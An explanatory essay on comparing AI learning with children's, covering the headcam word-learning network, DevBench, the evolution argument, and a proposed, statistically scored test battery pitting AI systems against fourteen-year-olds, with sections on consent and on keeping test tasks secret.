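A word count leaves out what a child was looking at when someone spoke. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on recordings from a camera that Sam, an Australian boy, wore at times between the ages of six months and two years. The recordings supplied 600,000 video frames, according to a press report quoted in Language Hat's *AI language learning whee*, and about 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s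 Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking hours.

The network learned to give high scores to frames and words that occurred together and low scores to mismatched pairs. The researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from Sam's recordings. It chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 67% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The network was good at "sand" and "car" but did no better than chance on "hand" and "room", according to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*. Lake noted that these are not the words children learn most easily.

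The network did far worse on standard pictures. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) included it in *DEVBENCH*, a benchmark of seven tasks with data from children and adults. This forerunner of LEVANTE-bench also compares patterns of answers, not just scores. In its picture-vocabulary task, people aged three and up hear a word such as "swordfish" and pick one of four pictures. The network's answers were no closer to people's than an untrained network's. This shows how little of a child's vocabulary the network acquired, but not that it failed to learn from what it had, because many of the words probably never came up in Sam's recordings.

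The network's score on one DevBench task is poor evidence that it had learned to see as infants do, because an untrained network scored higher. The task compares which pictures a model treats as similar with where infants aged 4 to 14 months look, and a higher score means a closer match. The network scored 0.14, the other trained models scored 0.03 or less, and the untrained network scored 0.25.

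### Do models grow up as they train?

DevBench also tested 32 copies of one model, OpenCLIP, saved at different points in its training. On picture vocabulary, the early copies answered most like younger children, and the later copies answered most like older children and adults.

This is suggestive, but the match may come mainly from guessing, as with the small models and younger children in LEVANTE-bench. The pattern also didn't hold on every DevBench task. On one in which adults pick the odd one out of three objects, OpenCLIP became less like people as it trained.

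Even a perfect match would not mean that OpenCLIP learns as efficiently as a child. By the end of training it had processed 32 billion pictures, counting repeats. Someone who looked at one picture every second for 16 hours a day would need about 1,500 years to see that many.

According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 BabyLM tests make a similar comparison for individual words. They use copies of each model saved during training to check whether it learns words in roughly the same order as children.

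### Did evolution do the child's training?

People who think these comparisons are unfair to machines often point out that hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a baby's brain, while a language model starts with random numbers. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI* that AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", whereas people are intelligent at simple things from the start. On this view, much of a model's training only makes up for what evolution has already given the child.

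Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be, because the sentences they hear fit countless possible rules, yet they reliably settle on the right ones. Bazin and colleagues argue that language models haven't refuted this, even though they learn grammar without such constraints, because models trained on only as many words as a child hears still fail on the constructions at issue. Those failures don't prove Chomsky right, since a better general learner might succeed.

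Evolution can supply working skills, since a foal can walk within hours of birth. But it can't have supplied anything like a model's training data. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, about 70 times as much. What children inherit must therefore be compact, such as a good way of learning and a few expectations about objects and people. *Is Evolutionary Educational Psychology Relevant in the Age of AI?* (Bjorklund, 2026) offers a compatible view, describing children's evolved abilities as "skeletal at birth" and developing through exploration, play and contact with others.

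The network that learned from Sam's recordings is some evidence that children can begin learning nouns with little built in. A researcher quoted in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* drew that conclusion, but only about the beginning of word learning.

If evolution counts as part of the child's training, decades of engineering should count as part of the machine's. Researchers tried and discarded many designs before they found ones that learn language well. Chollet's formula would put both under prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to express them in the same units. The evolution argument therefore can't show that models learn as efficiently as children overall, only that the ratio of words isn't a pure measure of how well each one learns.

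### What a word count leaves out

Children also see, touch and talk to people while they learn. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than language models get from text. Counting bytes instead of words can therefore change which learner counts as having had more experience, though much of what a child sees is repetitive or has nothing to do with language.

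Psychologists tend to put more weight on how children use what they see and hear. Gert Westermann, in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, credits children's active role in their own learning, in a rich social and physical world. Within a minute, a toddler can point at a dog, hear its name, call a cat by the same name and be corrected. A model trained on a fixed text can't influence what it is given next.

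The evidence on whether children need conversation to learn language is mixed. Some studies of children learning English found that speech addressed to them helped a lot and overheard speech helped very little. But Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.

Giving models some of these advantages has not helped much so far. Choshen and colleagues dropped BabyLM's separate tracks for pictures and interaction partly because few people entered. No model in the picture track had beaten the organizers' own models, and none in the interaction track had beaten the models that learned from text alone. This is weak evidence about children, since captioned photographs and a larger model's grades for short stories are poor substitutes for a parent. The picture track also had only one entry in 2025, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the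 way they supplied the images may have held models back.

### Where should the count begin?

The seventeen-year-old in LeCun's example learns to drive in 20 hours, but has already spent seventeen years learning how objects and people move. A model's apparent efficiency also depends on how much of its earlier experience we count. GPT-6 Astra can finish an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical player, which looks very efficient if we count only its experience in the game, but very inefficient if we also count its training.

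That earlier training also makes the quick learning possible. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which language models could pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 19 times what a twelve-year-old has heard. Counting experience only from the start of the new task is reasonable for testing how a model or an adolescent adapts to that task, but it can't support the claim that the model learns as efficiently as a person over a lifetime.

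For many purposes, a learner's history doesn't matter. A hospital that needs a translation system mainly wants to know how well it works. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* argues that history does matter, because models learn outside the culture in which babies learn, sometimes rely on memorization, and cost so much to train that large companies end up owning the best ones. The concentration of ownership is a good reason to want efficient learners. The hospital can check for the first two problems directly, by looking for offensive output and testing the system on sentences it is unlikely to have seen.

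Efficient learning matters in practice when there is little to learn from. Some of the languages in BabyBabelLM, the collection behind BabyLM's new track, have only about a million words of suitable text. A method that needs trillions of words in each language would be useless for them. A model that has already read trillions of words in other languages might manage with so little text, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with a grammar book for Kalamang, but much of its success would come from that earlier experience.

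## How would a valid test against adolescents be built and scored?

One workable design would compare machines with fourteen-year-olds on three kinds of task: getting through an unfamiliar obstacle course, noticing what someone on a video call really wants, and solving a new problem after a ten-minute lesson. Finding a fair sample of fourteen-year-olds and running enough tasks to tell a machine apart from them is harder than inventing the tasks.

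### Which age?

The best-known recent proposals compare machines with adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides ability into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

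This standard depends heavily on schooling. Any fourteen-year-old knows the answer to one sample question, which is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. But many adults with degrees couldn't give the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule or explain the role of Iran's Guardian Council, as other questions require. Apparently no group of adults took the whole set, so nobody knows how many would score 100%.

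*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and working out what percentage of the people each system beats in each of ten areas. The people would be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, because many real-world situations call for knowledge and skills that people fully develop only in adulthood. The framework is still a plan, and the systems in its charts are hypothetical.

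Fourteen-year-olds have an advantage over adults as a comparison group for everyday ability. Most can cook a simple meal, find their way across a town, cheer up a friend and pick up a new game, but they have no professional training. A test at their level therefore gives a system little chance to make up for missing everyday abilities with knowledge of law or chemistry. Adults are the right comparison for testing whether AI can do adults' work.

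Fourteen-year-olds are also easier to sample. In many countries nearly all of them are at school, including those who will later drop out and so would be missing from DeepMind's sample of adults. By seventeen, many have left school or chosen a specialty. Fifteen-year-olds would work about as well, but the age band should be narrow because adolescents are still changing quickly.

### Who counts as typical?

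A tester can't call a score typical without sampling a population. PISA picks schools at random and then picks pupils within them, and a test against adolescents should do the same. Volunteers from a school near a university would probably score higher than typical adolescents, though they would be much easier to recruit.

Existing data rarely provide a representative sample of adolescents. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares essays by AI models with 2,934 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18). It uses only student essays that scored 5 or 6 out of 6, so they show how good student writers write rather than typical ones. Online recruitment doesn't help either. *VISTA* (2026) tested a set of games on 106 people from Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in research and doesn't accept minors. Their average age was 39.

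Schooling and culture can also affect scores. A fourteen-year-old who plays a lot of board games may learn a new one faster, and people in Tokyo and Amsterdam may show polite reluctance in different ways. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns that psychology relies too much on people from rich Western countries, and that the training data of AI models has a similar bias. A model might therefore match adolescents in Chicago and do badly against those in Jakarta. The test needs a separate norm for each country and parallel versions in each language, as Tan and colleagues have for younger children. Each result should name the comparison population, for example "fourteen-year-olds at school in Poland".

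Researchers often leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 benchmarks for vision-language models and found that 49 reported human results, but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemistry and biology, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any important differences between their test and the machine's. Reports of tests against adolescents should include the same information.

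### A small battery

A pilot version could have 20 tasks of each kind.

| | Obstacle course | Live social scene | Ten-minute lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | judging what your own body can get past, and finding another way | noticing an unspoken wish and acting on it | learning a rule from an explanation and using it in a new case |
| Control | the same course with a passable and an impassable obstacle | the same words from someone willing and someone reluctant | a similar problem before the lesson |
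| Help allowed | none: no map and no remote control | sight and sound of the call, with no notes on expressions | pen and paper, or a plain scratchpad |
| Trials | 20 courses, two runs each | 20 scenes, two calls each | 20 lessons, two problems each |
| To pass a task | choose the right route both times | respond to the reluctance, and only to that | wrong before the lesson, right after it |

For the obstacle course, the tester first measures how high each participant can climb and how wide a gap each can cross, as Adolph did with babies. Every course has a short route with one obstacle and a longer way around. The obstacle is slightly within the participant's limit on one run and slightly beyond it on the other. A robot that always takes the long route or always takes the short route fails every task. The tester rearranges the course after the robot's makers have left the room, and records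 falls and times separately. A fourteen-year-old who uses a wheelchair takes the same test with different limits.

In one social scene, the participant and an actor plan a trip to the movies over a video call. The participant suggests Saturday, and the actor replies "Saturday's fine". The actor means it in one version of the call, but in the other hesitates, looks down and says it flatly, and the participant should ask whether another day would be better. As in the scene with Leo and Maya, a system that always asks about another day fails. In some scenes, the actor's voice is flat for an innocent reason, such as a cold.

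An actor who knows that the participant is a machine might unintentionally exaggerate the cues, much as Clever Hans's questioners gave away the answers. The actor should hear every participant, human or machine, through the same synthetic voice, with the same short delay and no picture. Scorers should read only what the participant said.

The lesson is a recorded explanation of an invented system, such as a notation for folding paper, with three worked examples. The problem afterward combines the rules in a way none of the examples did. If a participant solves the problem before the lesson, the tester switches to another lesson. If this happens often, the rules are too easy to guess. A separate group of adolescents should also try both problems without the lesson, to check that they don't improve just from practice.

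Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that tests of systems that learn should measure how fast they learn, how much they retain and how well they transfer what they learn to other tasks. The new problem tests transfer. Varying the length of the lesson would measure speed, and giving a similar problem a week later would measure retention. They also call the search for one standard set of tests "futile" because AI systems have too many different uses. That is a good reason not to treat these three tasks as a general measure of intelligence, but a narrower comparison with fourteen-year-olds can still be useful.

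A product that normally writes code or searches the web could take the test again with those tools. The tester should report that result separately, as ARC Prize now does for its two setups. A system without a robot should get a blank for the obstacle course rather than a zero or a pass.

Adolescents' fatigue limits the test more than any property of the machines does. Twenty lessons with their problems would take one person almost seven hours. Each adolescent could instead take five tasks of each kind over two 90-minute sessions, so that a sample of 400 gives 100 attempts at every task. Item response theory can then put everyone on one scale and estimate how ability varies across the group. PISA uses a similar design, in which no pupil answers every question.

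### How many attempts should a machine get?

An AI system can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI agent that passed 24 tasks at least once in five tries but only 12 of them every time. To address this problem, Kelly and colleagues require a model to answer four versions of a question correctly on four tries each.

People might do worse by this rule than the best models, which scored above 80%. Four people tried one version of each question and got 90.8% right on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept. If each answer were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21). A real person's mistakes would cluster on certain questions, so the true figure is probably higher, but the rule is clearly much harder than answering once.

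The strict rule suits a company that needs a dependable product. If adolescents try each task once, the fair comparison is with how often the machine succeeds on a single try. The tester can repeat the tasks to measure the machine's consistency, but should report that separately.

### How much can 20 tasks show?

Suppose a system tries 20 social tasks once each and passes 16. Its score is 80%, but another 20 tasks of the same kind might give a different result. The Wilson interval estimates the range in which its long-run success rate probably lies:

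(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks passed, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 16 tasks passed out of 20, the interval is about 58% to 92%.

That range is too wide to separate the system from many adolescents. If the typical fourteen-year-old passes 75% of such tasks in the long run, the system could be well above or well below typical. A weaker adolescent with a long-run rate of 65% would also pass at least 16 out of 20 about 12% of the time. If the system kept passing 80%, it would need about 290 tasks to bring the bottom of its range above 75%.

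Twenty tasks are still enough to detect a large gap. A system that passes only 5 of them has a range of 11% to 47%, so it is very probably worse than the typical adolescent in this example.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for small tests because the usual formula makes results look too certain. If a system passes 20 times out of 20, the usual formula gives a range of 100% to 100% for its true pass rate, while the Wilson interval gives 84% to 100%.

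Running 20 tasks five times each gives less evidence than running 100 different tasks, because a system that misreads a scene once will probably misread it again. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategy games, uncertainty intervals that allowed for similarity between repeats were typically about four times as wide as those that treated every repeat as new evidence.

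### What does an average hide?

The invented scores below are percentages of tasks passed.

| | Obstacle course | Social scene | Lesson | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fourteen-year-old | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| System A | 95 | 35 | 95 | 75 | 35 |
| System B | 75 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

Both systems' average scores match the typical fourteen-year-old's, but System A misses most social cues, and being good at obstacle courses won't help it notice that a friend is upset. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that their own total has the same problem, since a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new memories. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

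Counting passes has the same weakness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage with ten very different tasks, in which passing at least eight would count as strong evidence of general intelligence. A system could pass eight tasks and fail the other two completely.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise, using a family of averages that give more weight to low scores:

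M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, until M is the lowest score. For System A, M is 75 at p = 1 and about 60 at p = −1, while for System B it stays at about 75. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%.

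The 24% is not very robust, because it depends on the number Fourati substitutes for a zero score. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes M zero whenever p is zero or less. Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 16% at p = 0. Using a number a million times smaller would give about 4% for the same GPT-5 results.

A minimum in every area is easier to understand, but the tester has to decide how high to set it. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person in all ten of their areas matches at least half of the people in the sample. That is true in each area separately, but far fewer than half of the people would beat the median in all ten. If the areas were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would. People who do well in one area tend to do well in others, so the true number is higher, but the standard is still well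 above typical performance.

A fairer minimum for this battery is the score that 90% of fourteen-year-olds reach in each area. About 73% of them would reach it in all three areas if the areas were unrelated (0.9³), and probably more in practice. If the minimum for social scenes is 50%, System A fails and System B passes on raw scores. With 20 tasks, however, A's range is 18% to 57% and B's is 48% to 85%, so neither result is certain. With 100 tasks and the same scores, the ranges narrow to 26% to 45% and 60% to 78%, and both results are clear.

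The full test should therefore have about 100 tasks of each kind. A machine could be said to match the typical fourteen-year-old only if its average score was at least as high and it reached the minimum in every area. The tester should also publish all three scores, because reporting only the lowest would hide any improvement in the other areas.

### Consent and privacy

Fourteen-year-olds generally can't consent to research on their own. In the United States, federal rules for research on people usually require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, known as assent. European data protection law gives extra protection to children's personal data.

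Families should know what they are agreeing to, including that an AI company may use the results in its advertising. Some families would help a university but not a company, and they should be able to refuse either. A pupil may find it hard to say no to a teacher, so someone from outside the school should ask pupils to take part. Large payments can put pressure on families too.

The battery needs very little personal data. The actors can be adults who look young, and they never see or hear the adolescents directly. The software that changes the adolescents' voices can run on the tester's computer and delete the recordings once it has made a transcript. An observer with a checklist can score the obstacle course without filming it. The tester need not send any of the adolescents' speech or answers to the company whose system is being compared with them. The published results should leave out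 names and schools and combine small groups, since a score for the only wheelchair user in a small sample would identify that person.

Consent also affects validity. If only 40% of parents agree, and their children tend to do better at school, the norm will be too high and a machine will look worse than it is. The tester should report how many families refused and, if most did, not call the sample typical.

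### Keeping the tasks secret

Developers can train on any task they have seen, so the tasks have to stay unpublished. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts as examples and kept the rest private. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore has two hidden sets of 55 games each, a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for its competition.

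The adolescents could also describe the tasks online. Each of them sees only a quarter of the pilot tasks, which limits the damage.

New tasks have to differ from old ones in more than surface details. ARC-AGI-3 checks this by comparing programs written to solve its games. If one program can solve two games and is no more than half the combined length of two separate programs, the games are probably too similar. The same check is useful for lessons and social scenes, though people would have to judge how similar they are.

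Replacing tasks is expensive because each new set needs new results from adolescents. ARC Prize paid its adult testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. At the basic rate, two sessions for each of 400 adolescents would cost $92,000, excluding staff, actors and the course. Testing the machine is also expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 running GPT-6 Astra through its semi-private games at the highest reasoning setting and without preserved reasoning.

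Reusing some of the secret tasks in the next set would reduce the cost. Adolescents' results on the shared tasks would link the old norm to the new one, so a smaller sample might be enough. The shared tasks would also help detect contamination, since a system that has trained on them will probably do worse on equally difficult new ones.

### What a pass or a failure shows

The ratings assume that the tester has used enough tasks and that people of the right age have taken the same version.

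| Kind of task | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Children's IQ test | Weak evidence of general ability, since the total can combine very uneven skills | Moderate evidence of a weakness in that subtest, unless the format got in the way |
| School exam | Strong evidence that the system can answer such questions, but weak evidence of the everyday knowledge examiners take for granted | Strong evidence of a gap in that subject, if the system could read the questions properly |
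| New picture puzzles, without code | Strong evidence that it can see what those puzzles require | Strong evidence of weak vision, if larger and sharper pictures don't help |
| Picture puzzles, with code | Weak evidence about vision, but strong evidence that it can solve them with tools | Strong evidence that it can't yet do such work |
| Written false-belief story | Weak evidence that it would notice a social cue by itself | Moderate evidence of a gap, if people find the same story easy |
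| Live social scene with matched calls | Strong evidence that it notices such cues in that culture | Moderate evidence of a social weakness, since poor sight or hearing could also explain it |
| Race or course with a map or an operator | Strong evidence about movement, but almost none about judgment | Weak evidence about intelligence, since a motor may have failed |
| Unfamiliar course scaled to the body | Strong evidence of judgment about its own limits | Moderate evidence of poor judgment, since it may have misperceived the obstacle |
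| Household chores in a new home | Strong evidence of practical ability, if nobody helped | Weak evidence about the cause, since any of several abilities may be missing |
| Puzzle or game with a hidden rule | Strong evidence that it can find rules, if it hasn't practiced on similar ones | Moderate evidence that it can't, if it could keep its reasoning between moves |
| Short lesson with problems before and after | Strong evidence that it can learn from teaching, but none that it will remember | Moderate evidence of a learning problem, since it may know the rule and slip in using it |
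| Language learned from a child's share of words | Strong evidence of efficient learning, but only of what the test covers | Weak evidence about what large models can do, since they train on far more |
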